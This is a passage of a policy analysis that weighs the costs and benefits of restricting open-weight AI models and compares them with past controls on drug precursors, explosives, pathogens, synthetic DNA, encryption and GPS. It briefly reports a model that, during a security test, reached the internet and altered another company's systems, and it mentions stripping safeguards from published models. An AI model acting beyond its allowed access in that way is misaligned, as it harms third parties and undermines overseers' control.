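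Outsiders therefore cannot tell how officials valued misuse, or whether they tried to. Excluding open models could be reasonable if a review would lead to no useful action. Chinese developers might not take part in an American programme, and a user can strip the safeguards from any published model. But *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a trade group, the Little Tech Association. MacCarthy accepts their case against banning open models but says it doesn't justify exempting them from safety reviews.

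MacCarthy gives the example of Meta, which planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 after offering version 1.1 as a hosted model. During a security test, version 1.1 had reached the internet through a misconfiguration and altered another company's systems. Under the reported framework, a developer could avoid review of such a model by publishing its weights, the one form of release the developer cannot reverse. The government can still test open models separately, as CAISI did with Kimi K3 before its weights came out.

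### Europe and Britain

The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act estimated that bringing a typical high-risk system worth €170,000 into compliance would cost about €6,000 to €7,000, plus up to €7,500 for verification. It described the gains in safety and fundamental rights mainly in words rather than figures.

That assessment came before the Act's rules for general-purpose models and their open-source exemption, which legislators added during negotiations. They justified the exemption by citing open software's contribution to research, innovation and growth. Developers lose it if their model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training uses more than 10²⁵ operations. The Act uses this threshold instead of an estimate of harm, so developers have more duties for a model just above it than for one just below it, regardless of how much either would add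 to fraud or cyber attacks.

Britain published an impact assessment with its AI white paper in March 2023. The white paper proposed principles for existing regulators to apply but did not propose limits on publishing model weights, so officials had no such restriction to assess.

### Putting a price on each kind of harm

To estimate the harm from a release, officials need to know the cost of each kind of damage and how much damage the release adds. They have much better data on the cost than on the added damage.

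Fraud has the most usable records. The FBI's internet crime centre received reports of $16.6 billion in losses in 2024, and the true figure is higher because many victims never report. But some of the money is a transfer from victim to criminal, which Circular A-4 treats separately from real losses. An analyst who counted only half of the $16.6 billion would need twice the reduction in fraud to justify the same policy.

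Estimates of cyber damage vary more. The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated in 2018 that malicious cyber activity cost the American economy between $57 billion and $109 billion in 2016. A single attack can cause a large part of a year's damage. The White House put the worldwide cost of NotPetya, a Russian attack in 2017, at about $10 billion.

Regulators put a dollar figure on deaths using the value of a statistical life. At around $10 million a life, an attack that killed 1,000 people would count as a $10 billion loss, before adding injuries and economic damage. The 2003 version of Circular A-4 reports that most studies had found values between $1 million and $10 million, so the choice of study could change the total tenfold. The chance of such an attack is harder to estimate than the value of a life. The 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed at least 13 people and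 the 2001 anthrax letters killed five, but such cases are too few to estimate how often larger attacks will occur.

The only cost estimates for rare disasters are for specific scenarios, such as the $16 trillion estimate for the coronavirus pandemic. No records show the yearly chance that someone misusing an AI model will cause a similar disaster.

The table shows what a restriction costing $500 million a year would have to achieve if it prevented only one kind of harm.

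| Harm | Figure used | Reduction that would cover the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | $16.6 billion a year | 3% |
| Cyber attack | $57 billion to $109 billion a year | 0.5% to 0.9% |
| Deaths | $10 million each | 50 a year |
| Pandemic | $16 trillion | 1 in 32,000 off the yearly chance |

A real restriction might achieve part of each. If it cut fraud by 1% and prevented ten deaths a year, it would save $266 million. The remaining $234 million would have to come from reducing cyber damage or from lowering the yearly chance of a pandemic by about 1 in 68,000. The fraud figures include some cyber crime, so an analyst would have to avoid counting it twice.

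None of the four rows includes a number for how much harm an open model adds. Police reports seldom identify the model a criminal used. Controlled trials, such as the one Hong and colleagues ran with novices in a biology laboratory, can estimate a model's effect on a particular task but not the number of people who will attempt a crime.

### Break-even analysis

The table is a simple example of break-even analysis, which Circular A-4 recommends when important effects cannot be expressed in money. The analyst calculates how large a benefit would have to be to cover the cost, rather than estimating the benefit itself. American security agencies use the method because they cannot reliably estimate the chance of a terrorist attack. For instance, the Transportation Security Administration used it for its 2016 rule on airport body scanners.

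If a restriction costs *C* a year and the attack it guards against would cost *L*, the restriction breaks even when it reduces the yearly chance of the attack by

Δ*p* = *C* / *L*

A restriction that costs $500 million a year pays for itself if it cuts the yearly chance of a $50 billion harm by one percentage point.

This result implies that even a perfect restriction would fail the test for this harm if the chance was below 1% to begin with, because it could not reduce the chance by a whole percentage point. An imperfect restriction needs a higher initial chance to pass, because some attackers will find a substitute.

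| Share of attacks the restriction prevents | Yearly chance of attack needed without it |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 20% | 5% |
| 5% | 20% |

Break-even analysis can also test a decision to allow publication. In the running example, legitimate users gain $180.5 million a year from a release. If the only danger was a $50 billion attack, the gain would exceed the expected harm as long as the release raised the yearly chance of that attack by less than 0.36 percentage points. An official who allows the release because its benefits outweigh its risks has implicitly accepted a limit of this kind.

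In this analysis, officials still have to decide whether a one-point cut is plausible and how large a harm to assume. If they assume a $5 billion attack instead of a $50 billion one, the required cut is ten points, and with a $5 trillion attack it is a hundredth of a point. The $500 million should include compliance costs and the value of lost research, privacy and cyber defence, which is about as hard to price as misuse.

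A policy can pass the test even when a better one is available, so an official who tests only one policy may approve the worse option. Suppose the restriction would cut the chance of the $50 billion attack by 1.2 percentage points, while a $50 million programme to repair shared software would cut it by half a point. Both pass, but the expected net benefit is $100 million for the restriction and $200 million for the repairs.

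### Ignoring harms and exaggerating them

Critics of cost-benefit analysis complain that it ends up counting harms without a price as zero. In 2008, a federal appeals court upheld such a complaint in a case about fuel economy standards. Regulators had given no value to cutting carbon emissions because estimates varied so widely, and the court answered that the value was "certainly not zero".

NTIA treated misuse as harmful, but for the time being its recommendation left developers as free to publish as if misuse were harmless. The 2026 exclusion could make the problem worse, because the government learns less about models it does not review. However, NTIA put no monetary value on either misuse or the benefits of openness, so it is unclear which way these omissions biased the result. The diffusion rule also shows that a government can justify a restriction without putting a monetary value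 on the harm, since the Bureau restricted closed weights after describing the harm in words.

Others object that officials can justify almost any cost by imagining a sufficiently terrible attack. In 2011, the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart used break-even analysis to challenge this reasoning. They calculated that the increase in American homeland security spending after 2001 would be worthwhile only if it stopped 1,667 attacks a year, each causing $100 million in damage, their estimate for a successful car bomb in Times Square. That is more than four attacks a day, an implausible number, which suggests the spending was not worthwhile.

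The same calculation is much less useful when the hypothetical loss is a $16 trillion pandemic. A restriction that costs $500 million then has to cut the yearly chance of a pandemic by only 1 in 32,000 to be justified, and no test of a model could detect an effect that small. Officials could use the same reasoning to restrict search engines or biology textbooks. To justify restricting a model but not these, they would need evidence that the model adds more to the danger, such as a laboratory trial in which people with the model got further than people with only the internet.

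## What happened when access to other dual-use goods was restricted?

A laboratory trial can measure how much a model adds to a danger, but not whether restricting access to the model would work. The closest evidence comes from other dual-use goods (those with both peaceful and harmful uses), which governments have restricted for decades. The best measurements are of illegal drugs, because people take them so often that a change in supply shows up in hospital records within months.

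### Methamphetamine and its ingredients

In the 1990s, American laboratories made methamphetamine mainly from ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, which are also used in cold medicines. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) points out that making the drug is fairly simple, but making these two ingredients is a complex, large-scale industrial process. This meant there were few suppliers to watch. In mid-1995, the federal government shut down two suppliers that may have provided more than half of the ingredients used in illegal production.

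The effects were large and mostly short-lived. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) found that the price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions dropped by 50% and admissions for treatment by 35%. But the price returned to its old level within four months, and purity and admissions had nearly recovered within 18 months. The study found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime, which many police agencies had blamed on the drug.

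A control whose effect fades can still be worth having for a while. Suppose a restriction on an AI model initially halves the $200 million of annual harm in the running example, but the effect shrinks steadily to nothing over 18 months. The restriction prevents $75 million of harm in total. If it costs honest users $30 million a year, it is worth keeping for a little over a year. After two and a half years, its total cost equals its total benefit. Controls like this need an expiry date, or at least a regular review.

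The effect of a control also depends on where in the supply chain it applies. *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets* (Giommoni, 2024) reviews twelve studies by James Cunningham and colleagues of rules on precursors, the chemicals used to make a drug. American rules for wholesalers had large effects, while four federal limits on shop sales had little or none. In March 2007 Mexico closed a single company accused of importing pseudoephedrine illegally, and admissions for methamphetamine treatment fell by 56% in Mexico and 48% in Texas. Mexico's near-total ban on ephedrine and pseudoephedrine in 2008 was followed by a fall of only 15% in Mexico and none in Texas.

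Between 2004 and 2006, 35 American states restricted sales of cold medicines containing ingredients used to make methamphetamine, and most required buyers to show identification. These rules burdened people who wanted the medicines to treat colds. Dobkin and colleagues estimate that the laws cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36%, which was a real benefit because the laboratories produce toxic waste. But they found no change in methamphetamine consumption or in its quality-adjusted price, apparently because producers elsewhere, especially in Mexico, replaced the lost supply.

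Producers also switched ingredients. They bought tablets when federal rules covered bulk powder, then cold medicines in blister packs when the rules covered tablets. Regulators are still catching up with such substitutions. The European Union's drugs agency, EUDA (2026), announced controls on nine more drug precursors, starting in September 2026.

Researchers disagree about how long such controls work. Giommoni reports effects lasting up to eight years in some of Cunningham's studies, but criticises the studies for neglecting other explanations. The 1995 drop illustrates this problem. Cunningham's team links it to a federal regulation that took effect that August, but the action against the two suppliers came only a few months earlier, so their effects are hard to separate.

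### Explosives, and attacks that did not happen

Since September 2014 the European Union has restricted public access to seven chemicals that people can use to make explosives at home. The National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2017) summarises the European Commission's early findings. The amount of these chemicals on the market fell, partly because some retailers stopped selling them and some manufacturers stopped making them. Suppliers reported no significant economic losses. Licence applications fell after the first year in some countries, which suggests that many hobbyists and householders had found alternatives.

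Terrorists still obtained explosives after the EU restricted the chemicals used to make them. The European Commission lists several attacks with homemade explosives between 2015 and 2019, including those in Paris, Brussels, Manchester, London and Lyon. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019), which replaced the original rules, says they had "not adequately prevented criminals from acquiring" the chemicals. According to EUbusiness, the new rules restrict two more chemicals and require a criminal background check before anyone gets a licence.

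This list does not prove that the first rules failed, because attacks become widely known, while a plotter who gives up after a shop refuses a sale may never be noticed. Years without attacks are not proof that a control worked, either. The National Academies could not tell whether controls in Canada and Australia had affected terrorism, and Australia had passed several other counter-terrorism laws at about the same time.

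Rare events are weak evidence of whether a control works. Suppose a country has a 10% chance of a major bombing each year, and an effective control would halve it. Ten years without a bombing would happen 35% of the time if the control did nothing and 60% of the time if it worked. An official who initially thought the control was as likely to work as not should be only 63% confident in it after those ten years. A bombing in the first year would have lowered the official's confidence from 50% to 33%, even if the control had halved the danger.

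Attackers can also change weapons. Restricting chemicals might reduce bombings but lead some plotters to use vehicles or knives instead, so an analyst who counts only bombings will overestimate how many lives the restriction saved.

The effect of methamphetamine controls is easier to measure because the drug harms thousands of people every month. AI misuse for fraud also causes frequent harm, so officials could hope to measure the effect of a restriction within a year. AI help with a biological weapon is more like the bombings, but rarer. For such rare harms, officials can test how well the control works, for instance by sending researchers to try to buy the restricted good.

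### Dangerous pathogens

The two main kinds of control on biological research have covered pathogens and the DNA used to build them. In 1996 the US Congress ordered the health department to list dangerous pathogens and toxins, called select agents, and to regulate their transfer between laboratories. *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation* explains that Congress tightened the rules after the anthrax letters of 2001, partly by limiting who could have access to the agents.

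Dias and colleagues tried to measure the cost by counting research papers. *Pathogen Security* reports their results for two regulated pathogens and for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that was not regulated. The last column is $1 million divided by the number of papers.

| Subject of research | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
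| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | From $59,000 to $333,000 |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | From $71,000 to $167,000 |
| *Klebsiella* | 26 | 17 | From $38,000 to $59,000 |

Costs rose by about half even without the rules. With that increase divided out, they rose by a factor of 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola. These figures probably overstate how much the rules raised costs, because funding for research on both pathogens grew after 2001 and Dias and colleagues did not account for changes in the kind of work it paid for. The total number of papers also rose, so the rules did not stop the research.

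The benefit is even harder to estimate. The FBI concluded that the sender of the anthrax letters was an Army scientist whose job gave him access to anthrax, though he died before any trial. A list of approved users might not have kept him out, and AI companies' credential checks have the same weakness. Unlike most physical goods, pathogens also reproduce, so anyone who obtains a small sample and knows how to grow it has a supply. Some listed pathogens, including anthrax, also occur in nature.

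### Orders for synthetic DNA

Someone who cannot obtain a pathogen may try to build it from DNA made to order. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces concern about this to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Some companies began to screen orders voluntarily in the following years. Companies that screened had to pay for checks that mostly benefited people who had never bought DNA, while their competitors could skip them.

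An American policy of 5 November 2026 goes further. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences may buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. They must verify their customers, screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA), report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers new benchtop machines that make DNA, which may run only jobs that an approved screening system has authorised. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding at once and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

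Its penalties work through federal funding, so a privately funded laboratory can still buy from a company that doesn't screen. Two bills in Congress would extend screening to the whole American market, and according to NTI, major synthesis companies have endorsed legislation of this kind. Companies that already screen have a reason to support it, since a universal rule would impose the same costs on their competitors.

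王 (2026) describes other criticisms in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries that someone could spread an order for short pieces of DNA across several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the policy doesn't cover the many benchtop machines already in use, and that scientists can alter pathogens without synthesising them from scratch. Both nevertheless support screening.

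In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), the funder Sentinel Bio sets a target of having more than 80% of providers screen orders by 2030. If exactly 80% screened perfectly, a buyer who picked one provider at random would have a 20% chance of avoiding the check. A buyer who could try five without consequences would have a 67% chance of finding one that didn't screen. Reporting makes repeated attempts risky, because the first refusal may lead to a visit from the FBI. Monrad and colleagues also want buyers to be unable to tell which providers might let an order through.

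Researchers can measure this kind of control without waiting for an attack. In a test reported in 2024, an MIT team with FBI approval ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. The result suggests that voluntary screening was weak, and it is much better evidence about screening than the absence of an attack with synthetic DNA.

### Encryption that Americans could not export

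Encryption software is a much closer match for model weights, because a copy costs almost nothing and works as well as the original. It scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them, which both banks and criminals need. Until 1996 the United States treated strong encryption as a munition, and for most of the 1990s companies could not easily export encryption products unless the keys were weak. Netscape therefore made one version of its web browser with 128-bit keys for Americans and another with 40-bit keys for most foreigners.

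There are 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible 40-bit keys, and each additional bit doubles the number. In 1995 the French computer scientist Damien Doligez took eight days to find the key to a message encrypted by the export version of Netscape's browser. Three years later the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, spent less than $250,000 on a machine that tested about 90 billion keys a second. At that speed, trying every 40-bit key would take about 12 seconds, and trying every 128-bit key about 10²⁰ years.

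Foreigners could get strong encryption despite American export controls. PGP, a free American program, reached other countries soon after its release in 1991. The US government investigated its author, Phil Zimmermann, for about three years but never charged him. The export rules did not cover printed books, so PGP's supporters later printed its code and shipped it to Europe, where volunteers scanned it back into computers. In Australia, Eric Young wrote a free encryption library, and Farrell McKay released a program that restored full-strength encryption to the export version of Netscape. A 1999 survey by researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 foreign countries.

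Using McKay's program was like stripping the safeguards from an open-weight model today. The restriction mostly affected people who relied on the encryption that came with their browser. Some of them may have been careless criminals, so the controls probably helped American intelligence agencies read some messages. The agencies have kept the size of that benefit secret. But most members of a National Research Council committee saw classified evidence, and the committee concluded in 1996 that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm.

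By 2000 the export controls on encryption were hard to defend. American companies were losing sales to foreign rivals, online shopping needed secure connections, and courts were considering whether the rules violated free speech. In January 2000 the government began allowing exports of retail encryption products of any strength after a one-time review. Developers could publish encryption source code online if they notified the government.

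Many web servers continued to support the weak keys so that old browsers could connect. In 2015, fifteen years after the export rules ended, researchers showed that an attacker could trick modern browsers into using the keys as well. This attack, called FREAK, initially worked against more than a third of secure web servers with trusted certificates. Breaking one of the weak 512-bit keys took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing. A regulator who requires a weaker product for some users should therefore count the harm to everyone who may still depend on it years later.

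### Errors in the GPS signal

GPS had only one supplier, the American military, so nobody could publish a rival copy. For most of the 1990s, the military added deliberate errors to the civilian signal to keep enemies from using GPS to guide weapons. The errors limited the civilian signal's accuracy to about 100 metres, but the military's own receivers could remove them.

Users found a cheap way around the deliberate errors in the GPS signal. It relied on fixed stations whose exact positions were known. If the satellites placed a station 70 metres too far east, other receivers nearby would be off by about the same amount, so the station could broadcast a correction for them to apply. The US Coast Guard ran a network of such stations for ships, so one part of the government was paying to correct errors that another part was adding. During the 1991 Gulf War, the military turned the errors off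 because many of its troops were carrying civilian receivers.

President Clinton ended the deliberate degradation of civilian GPS signals in May 2000, and the White House said civilian users would get up to ten times the accuracy. For a rescue team looking for a hiker, a tenth of the error means a hundredth of the area to search. By then the military had shown that it could deny the signal in a particular region when needed. That was a better control because it disrupted GPS for people near a conflict instead of every driver and sailor in the world.

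### Which of these goods are most like AI models?

The table compares the goods and the two forms of access to AI models on five points. The entries are judgements, and goods within a row vary.

| Good | Physical or copyable | Suppliers | Substitutes | Detecting misuse | Value of ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methamphetamine ingredients | Physical | Few factories, many shops | Other chemicals, imported drugs | Fairly easy in total, from hospital and police records | Moderate |
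| Explosives ingredients | Physical | Many shops | Other chemicals and weapons | Possible when a purchase looks suspicious | Low for most households |
| Dangerous pathogens | Physical, but they reproduce | Laboratories and nature | Unlisted or synthetic pathogens | Hard before an attack | High for medicine |
| Synthetic DNA | Physical, made from copyable designs | Specialist companies, benchtop machines | Altering existing pathogens | Possible when someone places an order | Very high for research |
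| Strong encryption | Copyable | Anyone who can program it | Many foreign and free programs | Very hard | Very high |
| Accurate GPS | Broadcast signal | One military | Correction stations | Very hard | Very high |
| Hosted AI model | Copyable file that the host keeps | Few at the frontier | Open models some months behind | Possible from the host's records | High |
| Open weights | Copyable | Anyone with a copy | Other open models | Very hard | High |

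People quickly got around the controls on copyable goods, and the controls with the largest measured effects applied to a few suppliers of physical goods. Controls on physical goods did not always work, however, and limiting the sale of cold medicines in thousands of shops did little to reduce methamphetamine consumption. Having a single supplier was not enough either, since GPS users needed only a small correction that anyone could broadcast. A control lasts longest when misusers need something that few people can make and that nothing else can easily replace.

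The companies that host AI models are the closest parallel to the factories that made methamphetamine ingredients. Few companies supply the most capable models, and each can refuse customers and keep records. Their advantage is also temporary, since open models have trailed the best closed ones by roughly four to eight months, about as long as the methamphetamine market took to recover after 1995. A host's restrictions therefore delay misuse, and the delay is shorter if somebody steals the weights.

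Once a developer has published a model's weights, they are more like encryption software. But there are two reasons not to apply the encryption case to every model. First, the mathematics of strong encryption was already public, so a competent programmer anywhere could write a new version, whereas training a leading model takes a lot of computing power. This requirement limits the number of suppliers to regulate before publication, and is the reason for export controls on advanced chips. Second, encryption mainly protects its user, even if the user is a criminal. A model that could help someone design a pathogen or break into a hospital's network may do much more harm to others, so its benefits would have to be larger to justify releasing it.

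After publication, a government can still control any scarce physical input that the harm requires. Screening DNA orders works the same way whether the buyer got help from a hosted model, an open one or a textbook. A cyber attack requires no such input, because an attacker who has the weights needs only ordinary computers.

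## What can one country or developer achieve by restricting access alone?

American encryption controls failed largely because foreigners could write and share strong programs of their own. A country that stops its developers from publishing model weights runs the same risk, which economists call leakage. The word comes from climate policy, where a carbon tax in one country can move steel production and its emissions to another.

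If honest users and misusers could all switch to a foreign model equally easily, withholding the domestic one would achieve little except to take business from its developer. But honest users may find it harder to switch, because employers such as hospitals and defence contractors may have rules against Chinese software. Suppose the model in the running example stays unpublished, and a foreign release restores half of the $180.5 million of legitimate value and 90% of the $200 million of harm. The restriction then costs $90.25 million a year and prevents $20 million of harm. At that cost, it would be worthwhile only if the foreign release restored less than about 55% of the harm.

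### Harm that falls on other countries

Governments also have too little reason to restrict their own developers, because much of the harm happens in other countries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that these cross-border externalities are harder to address without strong international coordination.

Suppose there are ten countries like the one in the running example, and publishing a model anywhere costs each of them $19.5 million a year, after counting users' gains. The publisher's country also gains $50 million in new business, such as hosting contracts. If several countries publish equivalent models, they split that business equally. The table shows the result for one country.

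| | No other country publishes | All nine others publish |
|---|---|---|
| It withholds | $0 | −$19.5 million |
| It publishes | $30.5 million | −$14.5 million |

Publishing is better for that country in both columns. Yet each country loses $14.5 million if all ten publish and nothing if none does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

A country has more reason to hold back when the harm is larger. If publication cost each country $100 million instead of $19.5 million, a country that published alone would lose $50 million, so it would hold back as long as it trusted the others to do the same. If it expected another country to publish, it would still publish to get a share of the business. An agreement on the most dangerous capabilities should therefore be easier to sustain than one on fraud, although a government that expects the damage to fall mainly on its rivals may not want either agreement.

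A government that acts alone can try to extend its rules abroad. *AI regulation*, a journal article on conflicts between jurisdictions, models this as a sequence in which the government regulates, companies comply or try to evade the rules, and the government then either accepts some evasion or applies its rules across borders. Applying rules across borders works best on foreign companies that want the regulating country's customers. A developer that gives its weights away and earns nothing in that country would lose little by ignoring the rules.

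### The most willing publisher decides

Developers can publish too much even if they all care about everyone's welfare, because the most optimistic one can publish a model's weights without the others' agreement. Suppose that publishing a model would lose the world $19.5 million, but nobody knows this. Each developer that could publish such a model makes an honest estimate, with an independent error whose standard deviation is also $19.5 million, and publishes if the estimate is positive. A single developer has a 16% chance of publishing. With five developers, the chance that at least one publishes is 58%, and with ten it is 82%. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse.

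Ten developers could bring the risk back to 16% if each published only when its estimate showed a gain of at least $22 million, but this would also block some good releases. Averaging their estimates and following the result would work better, reducing the chance of a mistaken release to below 0.1%. Real developers would gain less from averaging, because they rely on similar tests and tend to make the same errors.

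The unilateralist's curse is helpful when releasing a model is a good idea, because no single cautious developer can prevent the release. The curse is also less serious for hosted models, because a host that was too optimistic can later withdraw access.

### From the June ban to DeepSeek's policy

The United States tried unilateral restriction in 2026, though on hosted models rather than published weights. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that on 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers worldwide. They returned on 1 July, after 18 days offline.

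On 13 June the Chinese developer Zhipu (Z.ai) released GLM-5.2. R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, a commentary from an American think tank that favours open models, puts its performance within one percentage point of the leading American models at about a fifth of the cost, but CAISI's tests, described earlier, put it several months behind. Zhipu must have prepared the release long before the ban, so the ban did not cause it. But the timing gave Zhipu good publicity, and its founder publicly lamented the "sudden restriction of certain frontier models". Within weeks, according to R Street Institute, hackers on Russian-language platforms were discussing how to remove the new model's safety controls.

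After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, some officials in Washington suggested export controls and other restrictions on the Chinese models themselves, MacCarthy reports, in retaliation for alleged distillation (training a model on a rival model's answers). By September the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was saying that sanctions were "on the table", according to an article in Lawfare. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models.

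The Chinese government might also restrict access. Observers had been predicting since January 2025 that it would force developers to close their models, but Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, noted in August that open releases had continued. Meinhardt and Nong (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, found that state support had contributed substantially to the success of China's open models and might not continue.

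The clearest sign of a change came from DeepSeek, which on 3 December published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks. The policy covers cyber attacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. In each area, DeepSeek compares a new model with the best existing ones, according to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi.

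| Tier | Compared with existing models | Conditions for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Analysis against "red lines", strict safeguards, approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Analysis showing a documented safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line, and committee approval |

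Before publishing any model, DeepSeek tests it without the guardrails of its hosted service, because those guardrails are not part of the published weights. At L2, it also prioritizes safeguards that still work after release and considers releasing the model in stages.

The policy leaves much to DeepSeek's judgement. The company keeps the record of the safety margin internally, and *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that the committee has at least seven members, all from the company's own teams, with outside experts invited when necessary. It is also unclear whether the policy still applies, because 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reported on 4 December that the file had disappeared from DeepSeek's website.

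### What export controls can still reach

Khawam argues that export controls can still work after a model's weights are public, but only at the right chokepoints, where only a few parties handle something scarce. The table applies this idea to a model that a foreign developer has already published.

| Control | What it can affect | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on chip exports | Training of later models, and running large models at scale | Copies already downloaded, and chips already sold |
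| Rules for domestic hosting companies | Easy access for ordinary customers | Foreign hosts, and people who run the model themselves |
| Sanctions on the publisher | Its income and its willingness to publish again | Use of the current model |
| Limits on domestic hosted models | Access to abilities that open models lack | Abilities that open models already have |

Chip controls look the most useful because the largest open models, such as Kimi K3, need dozens of specialised chips, but they work poorly for smaller models that run on ordinary machines. Rules for hosting companies mainly affect businesses that obey the law and want a reliable supplier, while a ransomware gang can rent computers elsewhere.

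Requiring export licenses for a country's own open models would effectively end open release. As an article in Just Security points out, developers would have to check who their customers were, which defeats the purpose of open access, and the controls would still do little about misuse at home. The June directive had a similar gap because it sorted users by nationality, which is a poor indicator of whether they mean harm.

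### Ceding ground or gaining time

Critics of restriction argue that it mainly helps foreign competitors. Another Just Security article says that most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to build a frontier model and will instead adapt open ones. If American developers stopped publishing them, these users would turn to Chinese models, and Chinese progress would probably not slow. The R Street Institute adds that the June ban showed foreign customers that Washington could switch off a model they depended on. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) therefore recommends dropping export controls that fail to achieve their aims.

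Much of the loss from restricting access alone falls on the country that does it rather than on the world. When a company in Nairobi replaces an American model with an equally good Chinese one, the American developer loses a customer, but the company still has a model. The world loses only if the replacement is worse, costs more to run or has weaker safeguards.

The critics also argue that restricting a model does not contain the capability. R Street Institute reports that two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, used older open models to get results comparable to those of Claude Mythos on the same code. Aisle compared its approach to "a thousand adequate detectives searching everywhere". These results are good evidence that cheap models can find serious flaws, but weaker evidence that they could have replaced Mythos, because a team searching code already known to contain flaws has an advantage,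 and Mythos's clearest lead was in writing exploits.

The argument that restrictions cede ground to rivals is stronger against denying models to foreigners than against safety rules for domestic developers. An article in Lawfare rejects both the idea that the United States can stay ahead by denying its best models to rivals and the idea that it must avoid regulating AI because China will not regulate it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) similarly calls the "wild west" of Chinese AI development largely a myth. DeepSeek's policy supports that view, though the policy is voluntary and not required by law.

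The case for restriction is that even a temporary delay can be valuable. Suppose withholding a model keeps comparable weights off the market for six months, until a foreign developer publishes them. Misusers could do half of the $200 million of annual harm with older tools, while honest users have no substitute. The delay then prevents $50 million of harm and costs honest users $90.25 million, a net loss of about $40 million. If defenders use the six months to reduce harm over the following two years by a tenth, they save another $40 million and the delay roughly breaks even. If they reduce it by a fifth, the delay is worth about $40 million, before subtracting the cost of the defenders' work. Giving honest users hosted access in the meantime would reduce the cost of the delay.

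By this standard, the June ban was badly designed. Eighteen days is too short to write and install most patches, and the ban took the models away from defenders along with everyone else. Staged access, as in Project Glasswing, at least gives defenders time to patch, though volunteers may also need payment to use it.

### Agreed limits on open release

Restricting access to a model causes a delay that lasts only until someone releases a comparable one. If four foreign developers were working independently, and each had the same chance of matching the model every month and would take 24 months on average, the first match would come after about six months on average.

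| Foreign developers still willing to publish | Average wait for comparable weights |
|---|---|
| 4 | 6 months |
| 3 | 8 months |
| 2 | 12 months |
| 1 | 24 months |

Persuading the first developer to hold back gains two months, persuading the second gains another four, and persuading the third gains another twelve. One developer's restraint therefore achieves little by itself, but it makes the next developer's restraint more valuable.

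Developers have been moving towards similar limits for some time. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced voluntary commitments that encouraged companies to identify red lines for dangerous capabilities and plan for models that crossed them (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). By August 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), OpenAI and Meta were converging on an unspoken rule that frontier models would be closed and open models would stay behind the frontier. In 2026 Moonshot adopted its rule on cyber capability and DeepSeek wrote its tiers. 观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent have also said they will reduce the cyber-attack abilities of their advanced models.

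These limits still differ. A model that only matches the best closed model at cyberattacks can pass under Moonshot's rule, but DeepSeek would place it in the L3 tier and require a documented margin.

Both companies also measure new models against existing ones, so other developers' releases can move the limits. If a rival publishes weights at the frontier, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model that would have been L2 becomes L1 and needs only the ordinary assessment. The developer most willing to publish then sets the standard for everyone, including companies with careful policies. According to 程, DeepSeek partly guards against this by recording a model's cumulative as well as marginal contribution to risk. A fixed ceiling, like OpenAI's "High" threshold, would not move when a rival released a more dangerous model.

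AI Frontiers opposes a permanent gap between open and closed models because it would leave users dependent on a few companies. It argued in 2025 that restrictions need confident evidence of harm, and that the best models then gave bad actors only negligible advantages. The second claim is out of date for cyber attacks, but the worry about dependence still applies. The article proposed that developers get outside evaluations before release, share the findings with bodies such as CAISI and AISI, and document their decisions. Adding outside evaluation to DeepSeek's L3 rule would let other developers and governments check the safety margin before relying on it.

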